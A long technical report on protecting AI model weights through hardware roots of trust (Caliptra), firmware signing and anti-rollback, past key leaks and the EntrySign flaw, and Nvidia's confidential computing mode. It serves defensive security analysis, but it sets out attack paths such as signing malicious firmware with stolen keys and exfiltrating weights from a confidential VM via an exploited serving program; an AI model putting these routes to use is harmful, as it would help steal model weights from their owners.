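Chip makers have traditionally designed their own roots of trust and kept them closed. Caliptra is an open-source alternative, a block of circuitry with its own firmware that any chip designer can build into a chip. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the project in 2022, and that December CHIPS Alliance (2022), a Linux Foundation group for open hardware, announced that the project had joined the group. Anyone can contribute to Caliptra or use it, but the four founders form its technical committee, which decides major questions by a three-quarters vote, according to the slides in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025).

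The Caliptra block contains a small RISC-V processor, cryptographic circuits, a key vault and a boot ROM. Its changeable firmware, written in Rust, has two parts, the first mutable code (FMC) and the runtime firmware. *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* (Kelly, 2025, Hot Chips talk) puts the complete version at about 1.64 million logic gates, around 62 percent of them for cryptography. This is far smaller than a data-centre GPU, which has tens of billions of transistors.

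#### What it measures

The version 2.0 specification from CHIPS Alliance (2025) describes two ways of using Caliptra. In passive mode, the only mode in version 1, the chip keeps its own boot process and Caliptra mainly keeps the record:

1. The chip's boot ROM and Caliptra's boot ROM start together.
2. The chip's ROM hands over Caliptra's firmware. Caliptra's ROM checks its signature, measures it and starts it.
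3. Each stage of the chip's own firmware sends Caliptra a hash of the next stage before running it.
4. Caliptra later signs reports of what it has recorded.

In step 3, Caliptra has to accept the hashes it receives. If an attacker exploits one stage of the chip's firmware, that stage could send a false hash for the next one. The record of earlier stages would still be correct. Caliptra's ROM can hold only eight measurements before its own firmware starts. If the chip sends more, the specification requires attestation to stay off until the next full reset, since an incomplete report could be misleading.

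Version 2.0 added a subsystem mode that gives Caliptra more control. In this mode, Caliptra authenticates its own firmware, then the firmware of a second controller that manages the rest of the chip. It also authorises the images that this controller loads afterwards.

Caliptra also records settings. The important ones for model weights are those that control debug features, some of which let an operator read a customer's data directly from the chip's registers.

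#### Its chain of keys

Caliptra applies DICE in layers. In simplified form:

CDI₁ = HMAC(CDI₀, H(FMC) ‖ security state ‖ owner's key)

CDI₂ = HMAC(CDI₁, H(runtime firmware))

CDI₀ comes from the chip's fuses, and the security state includes whether debugging is on. If the vendor updates only the runtime firmware, CDI₂ changes but CDI₁ stays the same. Turning on debugging changes both, even if the firmware is the same. The owner's key is included because the company that operates the chip, as well as the vendor, can sign the firmware.

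The fuses also have room for 32 bytes of random data that the chip's buyer can add after delivery. The keys then depend on this data as well as the UDS, so someone who copied the UDS in the factory or in transit can't derive them from that copy alone. The buyer has to register the new key securely when the chip arrives. The added data doesn't protect against someone who reads the fuses later, for example while the chip is away for repair.

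#### Post-quantum signatures and outside review

A large enough quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve signatures that most devices use now. Roots of trust are a particular concern because their circuits and ROM can't be changed after manufacture. From version 2.0, each Caliptra certificate has two signatures, one using elliptic-curve ECDSA and one using ML-DSA-87, a post-quantum standard. The accelerator for post-quantum cryptography uses almost a third of the logic gates that Kelly counted.

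In October 2025 CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced Caliptra 2.1, which added key management for encrypted storage drives and ML-KEM, a post-quantum method for exchanging keys. By August 2026 the project was presenting version 2.2, which can also receive firmware over USB, according to an industry conference programme published by CHIPS Alliance (2026). The programme also included a talk by two Microsoft engineers on letting a chip renew its identity certificates, which manufacturers usually treat as permanent.

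Outsiders can read Caliptra's circuit design, ROM and firmware, but not those of Nvidia's FSP. The security company NCC Group (2023) reviewed Caliptra for Microsoft in August and September 2023. According to the Microsoft blog post *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), independent firms formally verify the design, and the project publishes its tests and results.

Caliptra's design is public, but someone with a finished chip can't easily confirm that its circuits match that design, and the specification leaves physical design and manufacturing to each chip maker. Caliptra also wouldn't make the rest of a chip's firmware more open. If Nvidia built Caliptra into a GPU, Caliptra could sign a hash of GSP-RM, but outsiders still couldn't read GSP-RM.

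#### Which chips contain it

The project's pages don't name any accelerator or server CPU that contains Caliptra. The 2.0 specification describes it as a "committed intercept" for Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and for AMD's server chips, meaning a commitment to include it in a future product. The article *Caliptra*, published in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis soon after the project's launch, predicted that Google and Microsoft would require a Caliptra-based root of trust in all compute, networking, memory-controller and storage-controller chips supplied to their data centres.

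As of late 2026, AMD, Microsoft and Nvidia do not appear to have publicly confirmed that any of their shipping accelerators or server CPUs contain Caliptra. Some may contain it anyway, since chip makers rarely publish a full list of the blocks inside their products. Bryankel refers to "broad adoption", and ABI Research's *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* describes cloud companies as increasingly embedding Caliptra, but neither names a chip that contains it.

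Axiado offers Caliptra 1.0 as an option in its Trusted Control/Compute Units, which are security chips for server boards and so don't hold model weights. In its talk, Microsoft also said that all new Azure servers in 2025 include the Azure Integrated HSM, a separate chip for protecting keys.

For now, someone choosing where to run a model can't assume that the chip includes Caliptra. They can ask the chip maker whether it does. If so, they should also ask which version and mode it uses, because passive mode relies much more on the chip's other firmware.

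### What a valid report can't show

NVIDIA describes attestation as confirmation that systems are "authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended". A valid report is good evidence that a GPU is authentic and that its measured firmware is unmodified. It isn't evidence that the firmware operates as intended, because a hash identifies code but doesn't measure its quality.

The register flaw CVE-2024-0141 was in Nvidia's signed VBIOS, so a GPU with that VBIOS would presumably have matched its reference file. Nvidia can revoke the certificates behind a reference file, but the verifier's output includes the driver and VBIOS versions, so an owner who doesn't want to wait can set a minimum version. The output also shows whether secure boot and the GPU's debug features are on, and the owner should reject any GPU with debugging enabled.

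A report also can't show what has happened since the measurements were taken. If an attacker exploits a bug in GSP-RM while it is running, the firmware image that the GPU measured at start-up is still genuine, and its hash still matches. Requesting a new report doesn't necessarily help, because the nonce proves that the signature is recent, not that the GPU has measured its firmware again. Nvidia's list of checks refers to "runtime measurements", but this seems to mean the values in the GPU's report, as opposed to those in the reference files, so it isn't evidence that the GPU monitors its firmware continuously.

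A platform's firmware can change after the report. Google Cloud warns that the security processor on AMD servers, which produces the reports for confidential virtual machines, can receive firmware updates at any time. An owner may therefore have approved a machine that no longer runs the firmware version in its report. Requesting reports regularly would catch these updates, as well as a restart with different firmware.

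DICE helps an owner recover from an attack once the vendor has fixed the bug. An attacker who exploits Caliptra's runtime firmware and steals CDI₂ can keep signing reports as the vulnerable version indefinitely. But after an update, the chip calculates a new CDI₂ from CDI₁, which the runtime firmware never had access to, so the attacker can't produce the new key. Remote parties then only need to stop accepting the old version. If the attacker also stole CDI₁, the vendor would have to replace the FMC as well. No firmware update can fix a stolen UDS, and unless the buyer has added their own random data to the fuses, the only safe option is to stop trusting that chip.

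## Firmware signing keys and the vendor's power to update

An attestation report identifies the firmware a device started with, but the vendor decides which firmware counts as genuine, by signing each release with a secret key. Anyone else who obtains that key can sign firmware that also counts as genuine.

### Why every check ends in a signature

Chip makers store a public key, or its hash, in the silicon, and the boot ROM runs any firmware image with a valid signature from the matching secret key, including images the vendor writes later. If they stored the hash of a single permitted image instead, nobody could replace that image, even to fix a bug.

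Later stages have the same problem. On a Hopper GPU, Nvidia signs both GSP-FMC and GSP-RM, and outsiders have to trust Nvidia to guard the secret key well. Someone with that key could write and sign their own resource manager and use it to read the weights from GPU memory, without needing a bug in the firmware.

Attestation limits this power a little, because malicious firmware has a different hash. However, Nvidia's verifier accepts any measurement in a reference file that Nvidia has signed, so an attacker who could sign both firmware and reference files could make malicious firmware pass verification. An owner who accepts only hashes they recorded themselves would notice the change, but they would have to decide at every genuine update whether to trust the new hash, usually without seeing the source code.

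Someone still has to install the malicious firmware signed with a stolen key. A dishonest host administrator is in a good position to do that, and on many devices the signature check is the only thing that would otherwise stop them.

### The signers on one node

NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide* lists separate firmware updates for many parts of an eight-GPU server, including the management controller, the BIOS (the CPU's start-up firmware), the security chips that guard those two, the boards' programmable logic, the disks, the power supplies, the PCIe switches, two makes of network card and the GPU tray. NVIDIA distributes the updates, but other companies make some of the parts.

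| Firmware or software | Who normally signs it | What a malicious signed version could reach |
|---|---|---|
| GPU firmware | Nvidia | Weights in GPU memory |
| CPU microcode | AMD or Intel | Anything the CPU processes, including the memory of confidential virtual machines |
| CPU security processor | AMD (Intel signs the equivalent code for its CPUs) | The isolation of confidential virtual machines and the reports about them |
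| Server BIOS | Server maker | The host's start-up and its ordinary memory |
| Management controller | Server maker | Boot settings and other firmware, and through them the host |
| Network card | Card maker, which is Nvidia for ConnectX cards | Traffic through the card, and any main memory the IOMMU lets it read |
| Operating system | Often Microsoft for the first boot loader, then the Linux distributor | Everything in that machine, including decrypted weights |

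With a confidential virtual machine, only the signers of the GPU firmware, the CPU's code and the guest's operating system remain in the trusted base.

A vendor's firmware can also depend on another company's signing certificate. A network card carries a small program that the BIOS runs at start-up, and under secure boot the BIOS checks that program against a Microsoft certificate. Microsoft's 2011 certificate was close to expiring, so Nvidia moved its cards to a 2023 one. In *Changes in This Release*, Nvidia tells operators to add the new certificate to the BIOS and operating system, because secure boot would otherwise reject the card's program.

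A company may sign a package whose contents it can't inspect. Red Hat, a Linux distributor, says in *CVE-2024-36347*, its entry on a flaw in AMD processors, that it has little or no visibility into other vendors' firmware files and mostly passes them on.

### Refusing old firmware

Because old signatures stay valid, a fix protects the weights only once something refuses the flawed version.

The device itself can refuse it. The vendor puts a security version number in each signed image and raises it when a release fixes a serious flaw. The device keeps a minimum in fuses, which it can set but never clear, and runs an image only if

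valid signature and image's security version ≥ minimum

After the new version has started successfully, the device raises its minimum version and the old version permanently stops working. The number of fuses limits how often this can happen. If each increase used one fuse, a chip with 32 fuses could raise its minimum 32 times.

Anti-rollback does not protect against a stolen signing key, because the thief can sign an image with any version number. The vendor has to revoke the key, typically by setting a fuse that makes the chip ignore it. The chip must already hold a second key, or it would never accept firmware again.

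A key service can also enforce a minimum version, which model owners can lower if something goes wrong. But this minimum protects only their own weights, and their service won't start on a server that the company hasn't updated.

According to NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, once an operator installs firmware 1.8.0 or later on a Hopper system that uses the company's confidential computing features, NVIDIA doesn't support going back to 1.7.1 or earlier. The matrix doesn't explain whether the hardware rejects the older versions. If the hardware accepts them, an attacker might be able to install them without NVIDIA's support.

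The same page shows why operators like to be able to roll back firmware. Firmware 1.6.0 had a fault that could make a GPU disappear from the PCIe bus during start-up in one protected mode, and NVIDIA recommends 1.7.0 to avoid it. If such a faulty release also blocked rollback, operators would have to wait for the next release. NVIDIA's firmware guide for the DGX H100 has a chapter on forcing a downgrade, so at least some components still accept older versions.

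Operators would normally spread a firmware update across a fleet over days or weeks to keep the service running. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.2* estimates about 85 minutes for the CPU tray alone when an operator updates its components one after another from the 25.12.2 release. For 1,000 servers, that is about 1,400 server-hours, or more than 11,000 GPU-hours if the GPUs are idle throughout. If the key service rejected the old version from the first day, most servers couldn't load the model after a restart. If it accepted the old version until the last server was updated, an attacker could keep using that version in the meantime. An owner could reduce this risk by first updating the servers that hold the most valuable models, then requiring the new version for those models before the rest of the fleet is updated.

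### Stolen keys and a faulty check

#### Nvidia's code-signing certificates, 2022

In 2022, a hacking group called LAPSUS$ broke into Nvidia. The company confirmed in a statement that the intruder had taken employee credentials and proprietary information and was leaking it online, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia employee credentials, company data leaked in cybersecurity incident*. The group published about 20 gigabytes of the terabyte it said it had taken. HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware* reports that the leak included two certificates for signing drivers and programs.

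Both leaked Nvidia certificates had expired, one in 2014 and the other in 2018, but Windows still accepted them for drivers. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* reported that researchers found malware signed with them within hours of the warning about the leak. The malware targeted Windows computers, and these certificates don't sign GPU firmware. The theft still shows that an intruder obtained some of Nvidia's signing secrets, and that an expiry date doesn't help if the software that checks signatures ignores it.

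#### MSI's firmware keys, 2023

MSI, a Taiwanese maker of PCs and motherboards, lost much more sensitive keys in 2023. *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023), by the firmware security company Binarly, reports that the leak included firmware signing keys for 57 products and Intel Boot Guard keys for 166. Boot Guard checks the signature on a computer's first start-up code using a key whose hash the manufacturer has set in fuses. Anyone with the leaked keys could sign altered start-up code that affected machines would accept as genuine.

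Binarly looked through MSI's public firmware images and found no sign that the intruders had planted malicious code, but it was concerned about how long the keys would stay useful. Replacing a key can take years, and on some devices it is impossible by design because their fuses can't be rewritten.

Leaked keys can also affect other companies' products. Binarly found Intel and Supermicro devices that relied on a Boot Guard key from an earlier leak connected with Lenovo, and suggested that Intel might be generating keys for manufacturers. Intel, quoted about the MSI leak in Tom's Hardware's *Boot Guard Keys From MSI Hack Posted, Endangering PCs* (2023), said that the system manufacturer generates these keys and that they aren't Intel's own. Whoever generated the key, a buyer who chose a different brand to avoid it could still have bought a device that relied on it. Supermicro also makes servers,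 but the processor generations that Binarly named are mainly for PCs.

#### EntrySign, 2025

EntrySign was a flaw in how AMD's CPUs checked the signatures on microcode, the low-level code that determines how a processor carries out its instructions. It involved no stolen key. Five Google researchers reported it to AMD on 25 September 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025), and AMD published its bulletin on 3 February 2025. An attacker with administrator rights on the host could use it to load malicious microcode and break the secrecy of a virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for confidential virtual machines.

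AMD rated the flaw 7.2 out of 10, partly because the attacker must already be an administrator, but SEV-SNP is meant to keep administrators out. According to heise online's *AMD closes serious microcode vulnerability*, users of such technology in theory have to trust only the CPU's manufacturer, which builds the chain of signatures into the hardware and firmware. EntrySign broke that chain. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-7033, March 2025* (2025) warned that ordinary servers were also at risk, because the attacker could compromise the CPU's most privileged operating mode.

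The flaw affected every generation of AMD's EPYC server processors from the 7001 series, launched in 2017, to the 9005 series. AMD sent server makers a fix for most of them in December 2024 and aimed to send one for the 9005 series in April 2025.

Each server maker then had to build the fix into its own BIOS, and operators had to install it. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explains that an operating system update can't apply the fix alone, because the check happens too early in hardware start-up. The fix also changed the signature format, so a server with an old BIOS can't load newer microcode. Linux gives such servers the last compatible version, from October 2025. A server whose operator never updates the BIOS keeps the signature flaw and misses later microcode fixes. Ubuntu was still adapting its older releases in April 2026, 14 months after AMD's announcement.

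Model owners can check for themselves whether the cloud company has applied the fix. The attestation report from an SEV-SNP machine contains security version numbers, which they can compare with the minimums AMD published for each affected processor generation that supports such reports.

#### What this means for accelerators

None of these three failures involved accelerator firmware. The Nvidia certificates were for Windows software, the MSI keys were for PCs, and EntrySign was a flaw in server CPUs. EntrySign is still directly relevant to protecting weights, because they pass through the CPU's memory in readable form on their way to the GPU. The closest result on a GPU is the FAARM paper's attack on Arm's Mali chips, which start up differently from Nvidia's data-centre GPUs.

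This is weak evidence that accelerators' signature checks are sound. EntrySign went unreported for about seven years in some of the world's most widely used server processors, and researchers have had far less opportunity to study the boot ROMs of data-centre GPUs.

### The dispute over remote controls in Nvidia's chips

A vendor can also misuse its own key, or a government can force it to. In 2025 Nvidia faced suspicion about this from China, while some people in the US wanted it to build in remote controls, such as a "kill switch" that could disable a GPU. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches* traces the American proposals to concern that AI chips sold to China could threaten national security.

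China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its chips. The regulator demanded documentation of an alleged backdoor in the H20, a GPU that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export controls, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*.

David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer, denied the allegation in the company's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He wrote that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", and also opposed the American proposals. As a warning, he cited the Clipper chip, a US government encryption chip from the 1990s whose design let the authorities obtain the keys. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) describes Reber as a former US government cybersecurity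 official, which may have made his denial less convincing to Beijing.

A kill switch would stop a GPU without revealing the weights, so it matters less here than a backdoor that could read memory. Outsiders can't read the firmware, so they have little more than an accusation and a denial to judge whether the H20 had either. Nvidia has a strong commercial reason not to build a backdoor, since it would lose customers everywhere if one were discovered.

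However, Reber's denial concerned what the chips already contain. Nvidia could use its signing key to add a remote control or a leak in any later update, and the GPU would accept it. A data-centre operator can make this harder by delaying updates and keeping its GPUs off the internet, but an operator who refuses every update also misses the security fixes.

### The December 2026 cryptography statement

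Signatures are secure only as long as nobody can feasibly work out the secret key from the public one or produce a valid signature without it. An attacker who could do either wouldn't need to steal the key or find a flaw in the signature check.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods. They don't consider the weaknesses, which don't affect the post-quantum standards from the US agency NIST, an immediate threat to the public. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

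The statement doesn't mention firmware. It gives no reason to think that anyone can forge a firmware signature today, but it doesn't rule out forgery in the future. The risk depends on whether the weaknesses affect signatures, how much an attack costs, and which algorithm each device on the node uses. A firmware key could be worth a very expensive attack, because one key may cover every device of a generation.

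In *What do we do with keys?*, Garrett (2026), a firmware developer who stresses that he isn't a cryptographer, tries to infer which algorithms are in doubt by comparing advice from the US National Security Agency (NSA) with browser makers' plans. The NSA still allows RSA-2048, an older type of key, where legacy systems need it, but tells organisations to look for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521. Google's Chrome will stop trusting an important class of certificates that use the curve P-256, but will continue to trust the RSA-2048 equivalents. By the usual estimates P-256 is stronger than RSA-2048, so Garrett concludes that the curve is probably weaker than people thought, though he doesn't know by how much. He also suggests an innocent explanation for the NSA's wording, that the agency may know of no system that supports P-256 but not P-384.

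If he is right, the hardest cases will be boot ROMs and other hardware that can't change algorithms. Garrett points out that most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only RSA-2048 and P-256. Many servers use these security chips to store and sign boot measurements, so a forger might be able to fake the evidence about a machine's state as well as the firmware itself.

The risk to signatures also differs from the risk to encryption. *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a press release in which the NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Weights recorded as they crossed a network could be exposed this way. A forger can't change what a server ran last year, but a device that relies on a broken signature scheme remains open to attack until its owner fixes or replaces it.

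This makes the choice of new hardware important. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA's advisory asks operators of national security systems to triage equipment they can't patch, and that new purchases for those systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. The agency also warns that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later, according to *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Eight companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, supported a faster move in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Nvidia, AMD and Intel weren't among them, but that isn't evidence about their plans for firmware.

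### Limiting the signer's power

#### Post-quantum signatures

Replacing the algorithm protects against forgery, but the replacements have had less scrutiny. Schneier, a security expert, was surprised by the NSA's urgency because all the post-quantum algorithms are relatively new. In July 2026 Anthropic researchers used an AI model to significantly weaken HAWK, a candidate signature scheme that no production system used (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). Otto reports that later work on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum signature standard, ML-DSA, left Anthropic somewhat less confident in the standard's long-term security, though Anthropic had found no practical break.

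A device can require two signatures of different types, as Caliptra does, so that a forger has to break both. Another option is a hash-based signature, whose security depends only on the hash function. The NSA's approved list includes two such schemes, LMS and XMSS, for signing software and firmware. Each LMS or XMSS key can produce only a limited number of signatures, and the signer must record which parts of the key have been used to avoid reusing them. This is awkward for a busy website but manageable for a vendor that signs a few releases a month.

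#### Split signing authority

New algorithms don't help if a thief steals the key or the vendor turns hostile. Vendors can make theft harder by splitting the key into, say, five shares and requiring any three to sign. Someone who steals two shares, or bribes two employees, can't sign anything. A government order to sign would still work, because the company controls all five shares.

A chip could require signatures from both its vendor and its operator, so that neither could change the firmware alone. Caliptra already lets the operator sign as well as the vendor. Requiring both signatures could delay urgent fixes, and an operator that loses its key may be unable to update its chips. On a rented server, the operator is the cloud company, so the model owner would rely on that company to refuse a suspicious update from the vendor. The company would probably have to judge the update without seeing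 its source code.

#### Public logs of released firmware

A vendor that wanted to attack one customer would probably send the malicious firmware only to that customer, to avoid discovery. Binary transparency makes this harder by requiring the vendor to publish the hash of every release in a public log that it can add to but can't edit. Devices or key services refuse any firmware that isn't in the log. The vendor can still release malicious firmware, but doing so leaves a permanent public record.

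The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one value, the root, represents the whole list. To prove that a release is in the log, the operator supplies one hash per level, or about 20 for a log with a million entries. The verifier combines them with the release's own hash and checks that the result equals the root. Independent witnesses sign each root so that the operator can't show different logs to different customers.

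Nvidia's reference files alone don't provide this protection, because Nvidia could sign an extra file and give it to one customer without anyone else knowing. Google publishes a ledger, which the section on its TPU servers covers.

A log is useful only if somebody examines it. With closed firmware, researchers can compare successive binaries and ask about an unexplained release, but they could miss a well-hidden backdoor that every customer receives. If the source code is open and always builds to exactly the same binary, anyone can check that the logged hash matches that source.

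#### Independent review

Vendors that won't publish their source code can show it to a reviewer. The Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, launched a programme for this in 2023 called S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement). The vendor hires an approved security company, which examines the firmware and its source code in confidence. The company then issues a short signed report that gives the hash of the firmware it examined and lists any serious problems the vendor hasn't fixed.

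The hash makes the review more useful than a general certificate because it lets a model owner check whether a server's attestation report matches the reviewed firmware, provided the vendor documents how the device calculates its measurements. The reviewer also has to confirm that the source code produces the hashed binary, because otherwise a vendor could submit clean code and ship different firmware.

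The vendor pays for the review, and a reviewer can miss a flaw in a few weeks of work. Each new release also needs its own review, so an owner who accepts only reviewed firmware may have to run a version with a known flaw until the fix has been reviewed.

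## What Nvidia's confidential computing mode removes from the trusted base and what it adds

Public logs and outside reviews can limit what a chip vendor does with its signing key, but they don't stop a cloud company from reading a tenant's memory. On an ordinary server, anyone who controls the hypervisor can do that. Nvidia's confidential computing mode is meant to let a model owner use a rented GPU without trusting the hypervisor, the host operating system or the administrators who control them. Nvidia introduced the mode with its Hopper generation, and most CUDA applications run in it unchanged.

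### How the mode protects weights

Weights pass through main memory on their way to the GPU, so the GPU can't protect them alone. The Nvidia white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) lists Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture as CPU technologies that can protect them there. All three support confidential virtual machines (CVMs). The CPU gives each CVM its own temporary key, which the memory controller uses to encrypt whatever the CVM writes to its private memory. A CVM also has shared memory, which the host and devices can read. Current GPUs can access only the shared memory.

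In confidential mode, most of the GPU's memory becomes the Compute Protected Region. The host can normally read GPU memory and change the GPU's control registers through windows in the server's address space, called BARs. In this mode, a firewall on the GPU blocks the host from using BARs to reach the protected region and most of the registers. The weights in the region are still in plaintext, so their confidentiality depends on this firewall.

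The second rule is that once a GPU compute engine has used the protected region, the hardware blocks it from all other memory, so a program can't write the weights directly to memory the host can read. Data has to leave through a copy engine or the GSP, and both encrypt it first.

The encryption needs keys that the host doesn't have. The GSP and the Nvidia driver inside the CVM agree on a master secret through SPDM, an industry protocol for authenticating devices and setting up secure connections. They then derive separate keys from that secret for different engines and directions. Gu and colleagues counted six keys for the GSP, six for SEC2 and 32 for the copy engines, or 44 in all.

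Loading the weights then takes three steps:

1. The serving program decrypts the weights file in the CVM's private memory.
2. The CUDA library encrypts a chunk of the weights with a session key and puts it in a staging buffer in shared memory.
3. A copy engine fetches the chunk by DMA, checks that nobody has altered it and decrypts it into the protected region.

Answers come back the same way in reverse. Each channel's encryption also uses a counter that increases with every transfer, so a chunk that the host recorded and resent would fail the check.

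### What leaves the trusted base and what stays

| Component | Ordinary passthrough | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor, host operating system, administrators | Trusted | Out |
| BIOS and management controller | Trusted | Out |
| PCIe bus and shared memory | Trusted | Out, because they carry ciphertext |
| CPU and its security firmware | Trusted | Trusted, and now enforce the CVM's isolation |
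| GPU and its firmware | Trusted | Trusted, and now enforce the firewall |
| Guest operating system and Nvidia driver | Trusted | Trusted, and the driver now negotiates the keys |
| CUDA library and serving program | Trusted | Trusted, and CUDA now encrypts the weights |
| Attestation services | Not needed | Trusted to identify genuine, unmodified hardware and firmware |

The mode removes most of what the cloud company controls from the trusted base, but almost nothing that Nvidia supplies. It also adds cryptographic code that the owner must trust. Gu and colleagues found that CUDA encrypts and decrypts with the common OpenSSL library, and they learned which keys it used by loading a modified copy of that library. Someone who could replace OpenSSL inside a real CVM could learn the keys the same way, so the owner's measurements of the CVM need to cover it.

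The software that remains in the trusted base must also defend against the host. Programmers wrote most of the Linux kernel and the GPU driver on the assumption that the underlying machine was trustworthy, but in a CVM, a hostile host can send them malformed data through shared memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic similarly warn that when programs inside the protected environment fetch keys or look up network addresses, the host can pose as the server and try to exploit bugs in how they read its replies.

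These measures protect the weights only if the owner checks the attestation reports. NVIDIA (2025) documents a development mode in which the GPU is already marked as ready for work, so only the attestation check, which a GPU in this mode fails, would keep weights off it.

### An intruder in the serving program

If a company serves its model from a CVM on an attested GPU, and the code that reads user-uploaded images has an exploitable bug, an attacker can upload a file that lets them run their own code inside the serving program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list such parsing bugs among the main risks of confidential inference, along with flaws in other software installed in the protected environment, such as the Linux kernel or PyTorch.

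The attacker's code can read the weights without breaking any encryption. It can call the CUDA function that the program uses to collect its results, but pass it the address of the weights. A copy engine then encrypts the weights and puts them in the staging buffer, and CUDA decrypts them in private memory, where the attacker's code is running. Every protection has worked as designed, and a new attestation report would still pass.

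Confidential mode can make this theft harder to notice. The cloud company can't look inside the CVM, and Nvidia disables GPU profiling in this mode because the profiler could leak protected data. Network equipment that the intruder doesn't control can still count the data leaving the machine, so it could enforce an output limit like the one RAND proposed. Otherwise the owner has to rely on making the serving program hard to break into.

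### What IBM and Ohio State researchers found on an H100

Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University published their study of Nvidia's confidential computing mode at the MLSys conference in 2026. Their server had two AMD EPYC processors with SEV-SNP and eight H100 GPUs. The server didn't support confidential mode with several GPUs at once, so they passed one H100 through to a confidential virtual machine. They tested two guests with different versions of Linux, the Nvidia driver and CUDA.

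#### The register scan

Researchers first acted as a hostile administrator and read the GPU's whole 16-megabyte register window from the host in about 4.2 million four-byte reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94 percent of the reads returned a value and 80.25 percent returned an error. With it on, 99.78 percent returned zero, 0.19 percent returned an error, and 1,042 locations, or 0.02 percent, still returned a value.

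The firewall therefore hides almost everything from this kind of probe. Nvidia doesn't document the remaining 1,042 locations, so Gu and colleagues couldn't tell what they do and asked the company why the host needs them. A few may be harmless status readings such as temperature. The test covered only reads, so it doesn't show which registers a host could still write to. Write access matters too, since Nvidia's 2025 VBIOS flaw involved a register write that the firmware should have blocked.

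#### The six data paths

They then followed the data between the CVM and the GPU and found six separate routes, each with its own format and protection.

| Route | What it carries | Protection | What the host could still see or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Driver requests and replies | Encrypted contents | Message headers, queue positions and buffer addresses |
| Copies through the GSP | Small blocks that the driver reads or writes | Encrypted | Timing, which hints at the size of a copy |
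| Fault reports | Details of failed memory accesses | Encrypted | When a new report arrives |
| Unified memory | Page-table changes and page copies | Encrypted, except for signed set-up commands | The set-up commands, their queue and their completion signals |
| Memory wiping | Commands to erase freed pages | Signed, so the host can read but not alter them | The commands and the completion signals |
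| CUDA | Weights, user data and GPU programs | Apparently encrypted | Unknown |

On the first route, the positions that mark the next message in the queue are in plaintext, and a malicious host that changed them might make the GSP repeat, skip or reorder commands. Gu and colleagues judged that this could partly undermine the system's integrity, but they didn't demonstrate an attack that used it to steal anything.

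The completion signals for memory wiping look more worrying for weights, because a forged signal might make the driver treat a page as erased when it wasn't. But the whole GPU belongs to one CVM, so the page would normally go to another program in the same CVM. The GPU wipes its memory separately on reset, before the host can see it.

Most of these leaks reveal what the GPU is doing and when. This could help someone guess a model's architecture, which a weight thief also needs, but it doesn't include the weights themselves.

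The weights travel through CUDA, the route Gu and colleagues could say least about. They saw CUDA collect two sets of session keys, one for SEC2 and one for the copy engines, but described the rest as reasoned speculation because CUDA does the work itself without involving the open-source kernel driver.

A later test supports their guess. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Amean Asad and Ansgar Grunseid of the company Confidential.ai monitored OpenSSL while a B200 sent 8.25 gibibytes back to the CVM, and counted 17,505 decryption calls covering 8.44 gibibytes. So CUDA appears to encrypt bulk data, at least in that direction on that GPU. The test measured speed and was not a security audit, and a count of calls can't rule out mistakes in how CUDA uses its keys.

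Gu and colleagues reported their findings to Nvidia and recommended encrypting the metadata as well. They trace much of the problem to Nvidia's decision to keep old applications working, which meant adding protection to several older mechanisms separately.

### Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin

Large models need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink. Confidential mode on Hopper initially supported one GPU per CVM. Nvidia later added Protected PCIe, which gives one CVM all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches that connect them. Nvidia's notes confirm that this mode encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but not between GPUs, and Gu and colleagues attribute the omission to performance. No other tenant has a GPU on those links, so the remaining risk is someone who can tap the links or the switches in the server.

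Protected PCIe can't replace its session keys while the CVM is running. NVIDIA warns that an attacker with privileged access could collect a large amount of ciphertext made with the same key and try to break the encryption. The only remedy is to restart the CVM, which for a large model means loading the weights again.

Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs added NVLink encryption. Nvidia's August 2025 notes still limited each confidential virtual machine to one Blackwell GPU, but in 2026 Asad and Grunseid ran models across eight B200s with encrypted links.

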